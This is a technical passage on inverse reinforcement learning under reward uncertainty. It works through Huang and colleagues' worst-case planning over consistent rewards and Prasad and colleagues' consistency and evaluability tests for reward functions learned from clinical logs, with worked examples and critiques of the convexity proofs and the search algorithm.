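The tolerance ε is in units of reward, so whether the oracle accepts a set of weights depends on their scale. Huang and colleagues let each weight lie anywhere between −1 and 1 without fixing their total size. If the designer halves the rejected weights to 0.45 and 0.05, the gap also halves, to just under 0.2, and the oracle accepts them, although the ranking of policies is unchanged. Weights of zero are always consistent because they make every policy optimal. Fixing the sum of the weights, as in the example, avoids this problem. Measuring the gap as a ratio also avoids it. Huang and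 colleagues mention this as an alternative when values are positive, and Prasad and colleagues adopt it in a different form.

A designer can shrink the set by adding other knowledge. Huang and colleagues allow explicit inequalities, such as requiring a certain weight to be nonnegative. They also allow several experts, each with a separate tolerance and possibly a separate environment, in which case the weights must pass every expert's test.

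Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study what each additional demonstrator contributes. With finitely many states and known transition probabilities, they can describe all the rewards under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, without listing policies. They do this by adding one variable per state, an upper bound on the value that any policy can reach from there. The description then needs one inequality for each state–action pair and one for each demonstrator.

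Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's tolerance is below α/n, where n is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new one spends outside them. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time elsewhere, a tolerance below 0.002 guarantees that the set shrinks. This threshold is less strict than it sounds because the rewards for all state–action pairs add up to one in their setting, so each is small. The set can still contain useless rewards, such as one that pays the same for every action in every state.

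### Planning for the worst consistent reward

Huang and colleagues want the policy whose worst value over the consistent set is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{w\in\mathcal{P}_R}\; w\cdot\mu$$

This approach closely resembles apprenticeship learning, which tries to do at least as well as the expert under each of a set of basic rewards. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) asked why the two methods would ever return different policies. Huang and colleagues answer with an example that has two routes and two possible rewards.

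| Route | Value under w₁ | Value under w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 |

With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent, since the expert is optimal under w₁ and 20 below the optimum under w₂. Apprenticeship learning selects the top route because the bottom route does worse than the expert under w₁. Worst-case planning selects the bottom route because it guarantees a return of 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

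Lowering the tolerance doesn't make the two methods agree here. At ε = 15, w₂ alone is no longer consistent, but a blend of one part w₁ to five parts w₂ is. Under that blend, the top route is worth 75 and the bottom route is still worth 90.

By definition, no policy can beat the expert by more than ε under any reward in the consistent set, but the definition doesn't limit how much worse than the expert the chosen policy can do. If the top route earned 1,000 under w₁, worst-case planning would still take the bottom route, which would earn 910 less if w₁ were the true reward.

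*Minimax regret*, which *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies to uncertain rewards, handles this trade-off differently. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy under each possible reward, then selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the two-route problem, the largest shortfall is 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom route, so the bottom route is better by this criterion. If the top route's reward under w₁ were 1,000, the bottom route's largest shortfall would be 910 and the top route would be better.

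Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that planning for the worst reward can make a policy far too cautious. It may make sense for a car to avoid an unfamiliar object on the road, but an unfamiliar pattern on the floor is much less dangerous for a vacuuming robot. They assign probabilities to the possible rewards and maximise a mixture, weighted by the user, of the average value and the average over the worst few per cent of cases. They can also measure performance relative to the demonstrator. In the two-route problem, the most cautious version of that criterion would favour the top route, which never does worse than the expert. However, the designer has to specify how likely each reward is, which the consistent set doesn't require.

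### Two ways to find the policy

The worst-case problem is a linear program over feature expectations. The goal is to find the largest z such that some achievable μ has w · μ ≥ z for every consistent w. The program has too many constraints to write out, but the *ellipsoid method* only needs a separation oracle. The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, large enough to contain a solution. At each step, it tests the centre, uses the oracle's plane to discard the side that can't contain a solution, and draws an ellipsoid of smaller volume around what remains.

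To apply it, Huang and colleagues need an oracle for pairs (μ, z), which works in two stages:

1. Check whether any policy can achieve μ. The planner already finds the best achievable feature expectations for any weights, and a classic theorem in optimisation shows how to turn a procedure of that kind into a separation oracle.
2. Find the consistent w that gives μ the lowest value. This is a second optimisation, which uses the oracle for rewards. If z is higher than that lowest value, the constraint for that w gives the separating plane.

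The solution is a vector of feature expectations, so the designer still needs a policy that produces it. Some random mixture of the policies returned by the planner in the first stage has exactly these feature expectations. The final policy draws one policy from this mixture at the start of each run. With an exact polynomial-time planner, the whole procedure takes polynomial time, but running ellipsoid methods inside one another is slow.

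Their faster method treats the problem as a repeated game between the learner, who chooses policies, and an adversary, who chooses consistent rewards. Both use *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, a rule from online learning in which a player picks whatever would have done best so far after adding some random noise. In each round:

1. The learner adds up all the weights the adversary has chosen so far, adds noise and asks the planner for the best policy under the result.
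2. The adversary adds up the feature expectations of the learner's past policies, adds noise and chooses the consistent weights that give this total the lowest value.

After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a policy that picks one of the T policies at random for each run. The noise stops either player from being too predictable. This rule only has to compute the best response to a running total, whereas many other online-learning rules would have to keep a separate weight for every deterministic policy, which is impractical.

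Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the final policy's worst value is below the true optimum by no more than

$$\frac{k^2\left(6+4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\right)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where k is the number of features. The proof adds two bounds. The learner's total reward can't be far below that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, and the adversary's choices can't be far from those of the worst fixed reward. Each bound fails with probability at most ξ and contributes half of the error.

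The guarantee is weak for short runs. With three features, 20 rounds and ξ = 0.05, the error bound is about 26. On the scale that the proof assumes, values lie between −3 and 3, so no policy could be more than 6 below the optimum. The bound falls below 1 only after roughly 13,500 rounds. In practice, the method can converge much sooner. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, when the bound was still about 450.

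Each round also takes more computation than the learner's single call to the planner, because the adversary has to search the consistent set and calls the planner again to test each candidate reward. The 325 rounds took 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, even with a quicker cutting-plane method in place of the ellipsoid method. For this reason, one of the NeurIPS reviewers doubted that the approach would scale to problems with many dimensions.

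If an approximate planner can fall short of the best policy by up to η, the oracle may accept rewards that it should reject. It might accept two neighbouring rewards because the planner did poorly on both, then reject the reward halfway between them because the planner did well there, so the accepted set may not be convex. Huang and colleagues call this a "weird" separation oracle and show that it is still usable. It never rejects a consistent reward, and any reward it accepts would be consistent at a tolerance of ε + η. Multiplying accepted weights by ε/(ε + η) brings them back into the original set. The search then has nearly the same guarantee, provided that the planner can reach the accuracy the proof requires.

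### An unknown terrain and two unknown blocks

Huang and colleagues first tested the method on grids where each square has one of several terrains and the agent must reach a goal with a reward of 10. The expert's policy came from a 10 × 10 grid with four terrains, which had rewards of −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid in which a fifth terrain covered 20% of the squares. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.5, ran 5,000 rounds and averaged the policies from the last 2,500.

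Across 100 runs, the worst-case policy never entered the fifth terrain, and it divided its time among the other four much as the expert did. The comparison policy used the correct rewards for the four familiar terrains and a random reward between −1 and 0 for the fifth, so it sometimes crossed that terrain. When every move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the worst-case policy kept further away from the fifth terrain but occasionally ended up on it by accident.

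The expert never met the fifth terrain, so the demonstration places no limit on its weight, and the worst possible weight is the lowest one allowed. The agent avoids the terrain because it assumes this weight, and would do so even if the terrain were harmless. The lower limit is also necessary. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which unbounded rewards make the worst case infinitely bad for every policy, so the criterion can't rank them.

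The other test was cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Huang and colleagues added a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right, and didn't tell the agent the reward for passing either one. Each step of balancing earned 1 point. Expert A had learned with only the blue block present and lost 2 points for every step spent there. Expert B had learned with only the yellow block present and gained 2 points for every step there. Both experts tended to move right.

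With Expert A's policy alone, the agent stayed in a narrow range slightly right of centre and avoided both blocks. With both experts' policies, it ranged further right, over the yellow block. Expert B's behaviour would have made little sense if the yellow block were harmful, so adding Expert B's policy ruled out the rewards that had kept the agent away from that block. The planner was Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that does not necessarily find the best policy, so the theoretical guarantee does not strictly apply.

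These tests suit the method because the expert's environment differs from the agent's, and the method only requires the two to share the same features. Huang and colleagues say they therefore could not compare it directly with apprenticeship learning, because someone would first have to assign a reward to the unknown feature.

### The worst-case choice in the three-action example

With ε = 0.2, the first weight can be anything from 0.299 to 0.701. "Always A" and "always B" could each be worth as little as 0.299. Choosing A and B equally often guarantees 0.5. "Always C" guarantees 0.6, so C is the best worst-case choice, even though clinicians took it in only 1% of episodes.

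The other criteria lead to the same answer.

| Policy | Lowest value | Lowest value minus past behaviour's | Largest shortfall from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 0.501 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Always A | 0.299 | −0.202 | 0.402 |
| Always C | 0.600 | +0.099 | 0.101 |

A stricter tolerance would not make A or B the worst-case choice. C is always 0.099 better than past behaviour, so no reward is consistent if ε is below 0.099. At any higher tolerance, equal weights are consistent, and C is the only policy worth 0.6 under them, so C is the worst-case choice.

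Robustness to the reward is therefore different from closeness to past behaviour. C is a good hedge because it has a fair amount of both features, however often anyone tried it, but it is still the action we can't evaluate from the log. The consistent set limits how much better than the expert another policy may be, but not how different its actions may be.

The choice of C also depends on knowing that both features are good. If the weights could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, (−1, −1) would also be consistent, because past behaviour would be almost as good as the best policy under those weights. C would be worth −1.2, compared with −1 for A or B, so worst-case planning would avoid C. That would bring the policy closer to the log, but only because C has more of two features that might be harmful.

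### Why a log can't replace the planner

Averaging the discounted features over the logged trajectories usually gives a good estimate of the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, because the trajectories record what people actually did. But every test of a reward also needs the best policy for that reward and that policy's feature expectations. Huang and colleagues get these from a planner, which requires either knowing how the environment responds to any action or being able to experiment in it. A hospital log only records how patients responded to the treatments they received.

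*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) extends worst-case reasoning to other kinds of evidence and other decisions, but has the same limitation. Its algorithm estimates the demonstrators' policies from fixed batches of trajectories, and also collects new trajectories in the demonstrators' environments to learn those environments' dynamics.

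Uncertainty about the reward can remain large even when the environment is fully known. In one example, an algorithm must estimate how strongly a person prefers one driving policy to another from six pieces of feedback, one similar to a demonstration and the rest comparisons. The true value is 0.39, but the rewards that fit the feedback give values anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy the person prefers. Estimating the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to at most 0.82, while an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be off by 1.64.

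Prasad and colleagues have only the log, so they rely on importance-sampling estimates. A later section describes how they adapt the search to these estimates. In the three-action example, the estimated value of "always C" depends on how many C episodes happen to be in the log, and with ε = 0.2, so does the worst-case choice.

| Episodes of C in the log | Estimated value of "always C" | Worst-case choice |
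|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.42 | A and B, half the time each |
| 10 | 0.60 | C |
| 13 | 0.78 | None, because no reward is consistent |

In a log of 1,000 episodes, the number of C episodes has a standard deviation of about 3, so all three logs are quite likely. With thirteen C episodes, C appears to beat past behaviour by 0.28 whatever the weights, so by this method clinicians are not nearly optimal under any reward the designer is considering.

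## Two tests that make a reward admissible

Huang and colleagues test a reward with a planner. Prasad and colleagues have to use estimates from a log instead, and they call a reward *admissible* if it meets two conditions. Its best policy must perform roughly as well as past behaviour, and the log must contain enough evidence to show how well that policy performs.

### Why reject a reward that an expert proposed

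If a learned policy differs greatly from what the experts in the log did, Prasad and colleagues think the designer probably left out an important constraint, though the difference could be intended. For instance, if the designer penalises time on the ventilator but forgets the risk of having to put the breathing tube back in, the policy could take patients off the ventilator too early.

The condition on evidence applies even if the reward is exactly what the designer wants, because the log is the only way to check a policy before anyone uses it.

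A reward can meet one condition and fail the other. When clinicians differ a lot, their log may contain plenty of evidence about a policy that performs far from their average. For example, the three-action log has 495 episodes of A, so "always A" is easy to evaluate. But if the designer puts all the weight on the first feature, that policy has a value of 1, while past behaviour has a value of only 0.501.

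The argument from forgotten constraints is weaker when the experts share a known bias. Clinicians tend to be cautious about taking patients off ventilators, which lengthens hospital stays, and a designer may want a new policy to change that. Prasad and colleagues suggest a looser threshold when the experts are severely biased, but the designer can't determine how biased they are from the log alone.

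### The consistency test

Let μ_b be the feature expectations of past behaviour and μ those of the best policy for the weights w. Prasad and colleagues call w consistent if

$$\frac{1}{\Delta_c}\;\le\;\frac{w\cdot\mu_b}{w\cdot\mu}\;\le\;\Delta_c$$

The threshold Δ_c is at least 1, and the test requires both values to be positive. At Δ_c = 1.5, the value of past behaviour must be at least two-thirds and at most one and a half times the value of the best policy. In the three-action example with equal weights, the ratio is 0.501/0.6, or about 0.84, so the reward passes.

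Huang and colleagues mainly use the difference between the two values. Prasad and colleagues use the ratio instead because importance-sampling estimates vary so much in size. They also add a second limit, so that the best policy may look neither much better nor much worse than past behaviour. They describe the limits as guardrails because they don't want to assume that the experts were nearly optimal.

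When values are estimated, the policy chosen as best can score worse than the log. This can't happen with exact values, because past behaviour is one of the policies that the planner could have chosen. Suppose clinicians choose C with 1% probability, but a log of 1,000 episodes happens to contain only five with C. A learner that averages the rewards for each action still estimates 0.6 for C at equal weights and chooses it. Importance sampling then values "always C" at 5 × 100 × 0.6 / 1,000 = 0.30. Past behaviour appears to be worth 1.67 times as much, so the test rejects the reward.

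Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, explain why it helps to measure how far a reward is from making an expert optimal, instead of only checking whether it does. In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over cake and soup. One reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and everything else 0. Cake is the best choice under both, so requiring exact optimality would reject both rewards, even though the expert loses only 0.01 under the first but 1 under the second.

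Requiring exact optimality also makes the test sensitive to small changes in behaviour. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) shows that changing the expert's action in a single state can reduce the set of suitable rewards from a range to only the zero reward. A hospital log combines the habits of many people, so the test needs to allow some deviation from optimality.

Lazzati and colleagues also give a reason to test one reward at a time. They prove that estimating the whole set of suitable rewards can require observing the expert in every state, even if the rewards and the environment's dynamics are linear in known features. Their algorithms instead check whether a single proposed reward is suitable. When the data come from a fixed log with partial coverage, they find that this check needs "robust" measures of compatibility, because the log doesn't determine what happens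 in situations it doesn't cover. Prasad and colleagues handle this problem with a separate test.

### The evaluability test

A reward is *evaluable* if the lower confidence bound on its best policy's value is close enough to the estimate:

$$V_{\text{lb}}\;\ge\;(1-\Delta_e)\,w\cdot\mu$$

With Δ_e = 0.4, the bound must be at least 60% of the estimate. To use this as a condition on the weights, Prasad and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of features.

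Trajectory n contributes a vector of importance-weighted feature totals, μ̂⁽ⁿ⁾, and its weighted return is w · μ̂⁽ⁿ⁾. If there were only one feature, multiplying it by w would multiply its standard deviation by |w|. So the analyst can work out a deduction for each feature first and apply the weights afterwards. For feature k, the empirical Bernstein inequality of Maurer and Pontil gives the deduction

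$$d_k=\sqrt{\frac{2\,V_k\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

where V_k is the sample variance of that feature's weighted totals over the N trajectories. The cautious value of the feature depends on the sign of its weight:

$$\mu_{\text{lb}}[k]=\begin{cases}\mu[k]-d_k & \text{if } w[k]\ge 0\\[2pt] \mu[k]+d_k & \text{if } w[k]<0\end{cases}$$

The cautious assumption is that the policy will produce less of each rewarded feature than estimated and more of each penalised one. Suppose a policy's estimated totals are 4 ± 0.5 for a good feature with weight 0.5, and 2 ± 0.3 for a bad one with weight −0.5. The estimated value is 2 − 1 = 1. The cautious value is 0.5 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 2.3 = 0.6, which is 0.4 lower, so the reward just passes at Δ_e = 0.4.

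The test becomes w · μ_lb ≥ (1 − Δ_e) w · μ, which is the same as

$$\sum_k |w[k]|\,d_k\;\le\;\Delta_e\; w\cdot\mu$$

In other words, the combined deduction can't exceed a fixed share of the policy's estimated value.

Prasad and colleagues write the feature-by-feature bound as if it equalled the original one. In general it is lower, because it ignores the fact that errors in different features can offset each other. For example, if a policy chooses A and B equally often, with equal weights and δ = 0.05, every logged episode of A or B earns the same 0.5, so the deduction calculated directly from the value is only 0.004. Calculated feature by feature, the deduction is 0.043, because each feature is present in about half the episodes and absent in the rest. The approximation is conservative, but it can reject a reward whose best policy can be evaluated quite well from the log.

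They also leave out the final term of the bound, which depends on b, and say that the threshold Δ_e absorbs it. This makes little difference with the small b they use, because the term is less than 1% of b in a log of 1,000 episodes at 95% confidence. With b as large as the theorem requires, the term for "always A" with weights (1, 0) is 0.017, against an estimated value of 1. For "always C" it is 0.517, against an estimated value of 0.6. A single Δ_e can't account for both terms, and the omission most favours the policies with the least evidence.

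Testing many rewards on the same log also raises the chance of a false pass. Maurer and Pontil's paper corrects for this, given a fixed list of m candidates, by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2m/δ). For 100 policies at δ = 0.05, this makes the main deduction about 1.5 times as large. The bound for "always A" with weights (1, 0) would fall from about 91% of the estimate to 87%, so the correction is tolerable for well-supported policies. It requires the analyst to choose the policies without looking at the trajectories used to evaluate them.

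An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, differs in two of these definitions. It reverses the evaluability inequality, which would admit only rewards with loose bounds. It also calculates each importance weight from a single decision, without multiplying in the ratios for earlier decisions. For a policy that clinicians match 80% of the time, the weight after 20 matching decisions would be 1.25 instead of about 87. Estimates would look far steadier than they are, and would not account for how earlier treatment affects which states patients reach. The 2020 paper corrects the inequality and uses the full product.

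### Running both tests on one proposal

Prasad and colleagues combine the tests in a separation oracle. Given weights w, it works as follows:

1. Learn the best policy for w from the log, and estimate its feature expectations μ by importance sampling.
2. Calculate the cautious feature values μ_lb.
3. If w · (μ − Δ_c μ_b) > 0, the policy looks too much better than past behaviour. Reject w, and return the half-space where this expression is at most zero.
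4. If w · (μ_b − Δ_c μ) > 0, the policy looks too much worse than past behaviour. Reject w, and return the corresponding half-space.
5. If w · ((1 − Δ_e) μ − μ_lb) > 0, the lower bound is too far below the estimate. Reject w, and return the corresponding half-space.
6. Otherwise, accept w.

The table applies this to the three-action example, with Δ_c = 1.5, Δ_e = 0.4 and δ = 0.05. Like the paper, it leaves out the final term of the bound.

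| Weights | Best policy | Its value ÷ past behaviour's | Lower bound ÷ estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Always A | 2.00 | 0.91 | Not consistent |
| (0.7, 0.3) | Always A | 1.40 | 0.91 | Admissible |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Always C | 1.20 | 0.15 | Not evaluable |
| (0.3, 0.7) | Always B | 1.40 | 0.91 | Admissible |
| (0, 1) | Always B | 2.00 | 0.91 | Not consistent |

At equal weights, subtracting the deduction of 0.51 from C's estimated value of 0.6 leaves a bound of 0.09, below the 0.36 the test requires. The extreme weights have the opposite problem, because the log has plenty of evidence about A and B but past behaviour earns only half as much.

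Which weights are admissible depends mostly on the thresholds. If Δ_c rose to 2, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also be admissible. Equal weights would need a Δ_e of about 0.86, which means accepting a lower bound at only 14% of the estimate. Prasad and colleagues say that the choice of thresholds should depend on how exploratory or suboptimal the logged behaviour is, and on how much uncertainty is acceptable when a new policy goes into use. They give no formula for either threshold. If the thresholds are too tight, no reward may be admissible.

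### A map with four directions

Prasad and colleagues built a simple two-dimensional map to show what the sets look like. An agent moves left, right, up or down in steps of random length, about 0.4 on average. The true reward is the average of the agent's two coordinates, so it should head for the top right corner. They trained a policy on this reward, then recorded 1,000 trajectories from a biased version of the policy that sometimes moved left instead.

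They then tried a range of positive and negative weights on the two coordinates, with absolute values adding up to one. For each pair they trained a policy, estimated its feature expectations from the log and ran the tests.

With Δ_c = 17, about half of the weight pairs were consistent. These included every pair that gave at least one coordinate a weight above 0.5, while pairs with a large negative weight on either coordinate were rejected. With Δ_c = 3, only the true reward of (0.5, 0.5) remained. The evaluability test also admitted only the true reward once Δ_e was tightened to 0.1.

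At looser thresholds the two sets overlapped a good deal, but neither contained the other. The evaluable set was skewed towards rewards that favoured moving left. These had tighter bounds than rewards that favoured moving down, because the biased policy often went left and rarely went down.

The tests recover the reward behind the data, which is reassuring, but this is a favourable case. The designer's features are exactly the ones in the true reward, and the logged policy was trained to maximise that reward before Prasad and colleagues added the bias. In a hospital, clinicians may be pursuing something that the features don't capture, and then no choice of weights would give the true reward.

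The overlap may also come partly from how Prasad and colleagues estimate values. As described, the logging policy can take at most two actions at any position: left and whichever action the trained policy prefers. If a new policy chooses another action at the start, no logged trajectory can match it, so importance sampling estimates its value as zero. A reward whose best policy does this can fail the consistency test simply because the log has no data on that policy. Prasad and colleagues expect the two sets to differ more where practice varies, as it does among clinicians.

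### Adding a constant loosens the ratio

On the map, Prasad and colleagues also add a constant reward of 14 at every step before running the tests, which makes the thresholds hard to interpret. They add it because coordinates and weights can be negative, so a policy's value can be negative too, and the consistency test can then give the wrong result. For example, if past behaviour and the best policy are both worth −1, past behaviour is optimal, but the condition w · μ ≤ Δ_c w · μ_b becomes −1 ≤ −Δ_c, which is false for any Δ_c above 1.

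If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to each reward raises all policies' values equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. But it brings the ratio of any two values closer to 1. Let K be the discounted total of the constant over an episode. The limit on how much better the best policy may be becomes

$$V^*+K\le\Delta_c\,(V^{\pi_b}+K)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad V^*\le\Delta_c V^{\pi_b}+(\Delta_c-1)K$$

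where V* is the best policy's value. The last term is extra room, and the designer can make it as large as they like by choosing a larger constant. The table shows the effect in the three-action example.

| Constant added to every reward | Best ÷ past value at (1, 0) | Best ÷ past value at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 14 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

Every pair of non-negative weights passes at Δ_c = 1.5 with a constant of 1, and at Δ_c = 1.04 with a constant of 14. The actions, the log and the best policies are the same in each row, so a threshold of 3 on the map can be compared with a threshold of 3 in another problem only if both have the same baseline.

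If episodes can end early, a constant reward may also change which policy is best, since longer episodes collect more of it. Adding the constant only after training the policies avoids this, and Prasad and colleagues appear to do so on the map.

The constant cancels when we take the difference between the two values, but doubling all the weights doubles the difference. *Reward Compatibility* and *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* both use the difference, and the latter analyses a ratio as an alternative in an appendix. The designer has to fix and justify the baseline when using a ratio, or the scale when using a difference.

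### Similar value can mean different treatment

In the 2019 abstract, Prasad and colleagues described admissible rewards as those whose policies "do not diverge too far from past behaviour". They changed this in the published abstract to "do not deviate too far in performance from prior behaviour". The newer wording is more accurate because the consistency test compares only values.

In the three-action example, equal weights pass the consistency test at Δ_c = 1.5, although their best policy always takes C, the rarest action, which clinicians chose in 1% of episodes. Tightening the threshold increases the share of passing rewards that lead to C. At Δ_c = 1.2, the first weight has to lie between about 0.399 and 0.601, and C is the best action for almost all of that range. Below about 1.198, no reward is consistent.

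With equal weights, A and B are each worth 0.5, the lowest value any policy can have, and C is worth 0.6. Past behaviour is worth 0.501, so it is almost as bad as possible under this reward. The reward still passes the ratio test because the best policy is worth only 20% more than the worst.

This is a problem for the argument about forgotten constraints, because the consistency test can detect an omission only if the omission makes past behaviour look poor. Suppose clinicians avoid C because of a side effect that neither feature records. Under the incomplete reward, avoiding C loses only about a sixth of the best possible value, so clinicians appear to be doing reasonably well and the test does not warn the designer that the reward is incomplete.

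In this example, the evaluability test keeps the policy away from C, but only because the log is small. If clinicians kept choosing the three actions in the same proportions until the log had 5,000 episodes, 50 of them would include C. The lower bound for "always C" would then rise to about 62% of the estimate, enough to pass at Δ_e = 0.4. Equal weights would become admissible, and the resulting policy would disagree with clinicians in 99% of cases.

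If C has an unrecorded side effect, the extra data only increase confidence in a bad policy. Neither test directly limits the actions, so a designer who wants treatment to stay close to past practice also has to limit them.

### Where the convexity proofs hold

Prasad and colleagues state that the consistent set and the evaluable set are both convex if an exact planner is available. In their proofs, they note that each condition is linear in w and then rely on the argument of Huang and colleagues. The check below, which is not from the paper, supports the claim for the consistent set but not for the evaluable set.

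The limit on how much better the best policy may be gives a convex set for the same reason as Huang and colleagues' condition. It requires w · (μ′ − Δ_c μ_b) ≤ 0 for *every* policy's feature expectations μ′, so the set is an intersection of half-spaces that do not depend on w.

The limit on how much worse the best policy may be than past behaviour doesn't have this structure, but it is redundant when the planner is exact. The best policy is then never worse than past behaviour, so every reward satisfies the limit as long as values are positive.

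A lower limit that excludes some rewards can make the set of admissible rewards non-convex, as a calculation by Lazzati and colleagues shows. They let the designer specify that the expert falls short of the optimum by at least L and at most U. In a small case they construct, two states are equally likely, and one of two actions earns θ in either state while the other earns nothing. The expert takes a different action in each state. The best policy always takes the better action and gains |θ|/2 over the expert. If the shortfall must be between 0.1 and 0.2, θ can be 0.3 or −0.3 but not their average, 0.

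The evaluability condition is linear only for a fixed policy. For any one policy, the weights w that make its bound tight enough form a convex set, even allowing for changes of sign. But the test applies only to the best policy for each w, and that policy changes with w. The evaluable set is therefore a union of convex sets, one for each policy, so it need not be convex.

The three-action example shows that the set of evaluable weights isn't convex. With Δ_e = 0.4, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both evaluable, with bounds at about 91% of their estimates. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), is not evaluable because its bound is only about 15% of its estimate. The evaluable weights are those with the first weight below 0.4 or above 0.6. Adding the consistency test at Δ_c = 1.5 removes the outer ends of these two ranges but leaves the gap between them, so the admissible set isn't convex either.

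Estimation error makes this harder. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the set may not be convex when the planner is approximate and the feature expectations come from importance sampling. They say that the oracle still accepts every point in the set, citing Huang and colleagues' result about the "weird" oracle. But that result relies on an approximate planner never overstating the best value, and importance sampling can err in either direction. If the log contained thirteen C episodes, "always C" would appear to be worth 0.78 at equal weights, about 1.56 times the value of past behaviour. The oracle would then reject the weights as inconsistent at Δ_c = 1.5, although the true ratio is 1.2.

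None of this prevents a designer from testing one proposed reward, because steps 3 to 5 check that reward directly. The half-spaces that the oracle returns are less reliable. When it rejects (1, 0) as inconsistent, the half-space correctly limits the first weight to about 0.75. When it rejects (0.5, 0.5) as unevaluable, the half-space comes from the features of "always C", and the condition is

$$0.273\,(w_1+w_2)\le 0$$

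No pair of non-negative weights that sum to one satisfies this. The half-space therefore excludes (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), although the oracle would accept either if the designer proposed it. This happens because the half-space is based on a policy that neither reward would lead to. Any search that treats these half-spaces as permanent limits could discard every admissible reward after a single failed test.

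## Searching for the nearest admissible reward: two control tasks and a simulated HIV treatment

When a designer's weights fail either test, Prasad and colleagues search for the closest admissible weights, to keep as much as possible of what the designer asked for. They tried this search on a simulated HIV treatment. They also tested a grid of rewards, one at a time, on the same simulator and two standard control tasks.

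### How the search repairs a guess

The search starts from the designer's weights, w₀, and repeats four steps:

1. Add random noise to the weights and learn the best policy for the result from the log.
2. Estimate that policy's feature expectations, add noise to those as well, and run the two tests.
3. If a test fails, take the half-space it returns and find the weights inside it that are closest to w₀.
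4. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

After T rounds, the search returns the average of the weights from all rounds, together with a policy that picks one of the T learned policies at random.

Suppose the designer in the three-action example proposes weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with Δ_c = 1.5 and Δ_e = 0.4. Without the noise, the best policy is "always A", which looks too much better than past behaviour. The half-space limits the first weight to about 0.75, so the closest permitted weights are (0.75, 0.25). These pass both tests, so the repair ends after one round.

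If the designer instead starts from equal weights, the best policy is "always C", which fails the evaluability test, and the resulting half-space excludes every pair of non-negative weights. If the designer allows negative weights and keeps their absolute values summing to one, the closest permitted weights are (0.5, −0.5) or the mirror image. Under (0.5, −0.5), the best policy is "always A" and past behaviour has zero value, so the consistency test fails. The half-space from that failure contains the original equal weights, so the search returns to them as the closest permitted choice.

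Without noise, the search would alternate between these two rewards forever. Their average, rescaled, is (1, 0), which also fails. Weights of about (0.61, 0.39) are admissible and very close to the designer's guess, but the search misses them because each round uses only the latest half-space. Keeping the earlier half-spaces would not help here, since the first already excludes every admissible reward with non-negative weights.

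### What changed from the worst-case algorithm

Prasad and colleagues adapt the search from Huang and colleagues' follow-the-perturbed-leader method, in which an adversary picks the consistent weights that make the learner's past policies look worst. They remove the adversary and instead choose the weights closest to w₀.

Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, proved that a player who follows the perturbed leader does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, with a total shortfall over T rounds that grows only as √T. Their proof requires each round's loss to be linear, meaning the dot product of the player's decision and a vector that the player sees afterwards. Huang and colleagues apply the result to both the learner and the adversary, which is valid because the value w · μ is linear in each one's decision. The distance from w to w₀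 is not linear and is not the learner's loss, so the adversary's half of the proof no longer applies.

Some online learning algorithms can handle nonlinear costs. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a perturbed-leader method for convex costs that replaces each cost with its gradient and averages the choice over the noise. *Online learning for min-max discrete problems* (2019) mentions extensions to submodular and nonconvex problems. But these are different algorithms with their own proofs. The search used here would need a proof that the final weights are admissible and close to w₀, and that the final policy is nearly the best one for those weights, but Prasad and colleagues don't give one.

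The noise is also hard to justify. Its purpose is to stop an adversary from exploiting a predictable player, and w₀ is not an adversary. As printed, the algorithm draws the noise for each weight uniformly between 0 and k√T, where k is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. With three features and twenty rounds, the noise can reach 13.4, although the weights' absolute values sum to only one. Huang and colleagues add noise of this size once to a running total, so it matters less as the total grows. In the algorithm Prasad and colleagues print, the noise is inside the sum and so grows with the total. A weight of −1/3 would then stay negative in only about 2.5% of draws. The accompanying text describes a "small perturbation", so the code probably added less noise than the printed algorithm does.

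Prasad and colleagues average the weights as well as the policies. Huang and colleagues average only the policies, which is safe because anyone can run a random mixture of policies. Averaging weights is safe only if the admissible set is convex, which it may not be. In the three-action example, (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) are both admissible but their average is not. The averaged policy may also be suboptimal for the averaged weights. If the search had learned "always A" for one pair and "always B" for the other, the mixture would be worth 0.5 at equal weights, while C is worth 0.6. A designer can run both tests again on the final weights, but Prasad and colleagues don't report doing so.

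### Three tasks with a known reward

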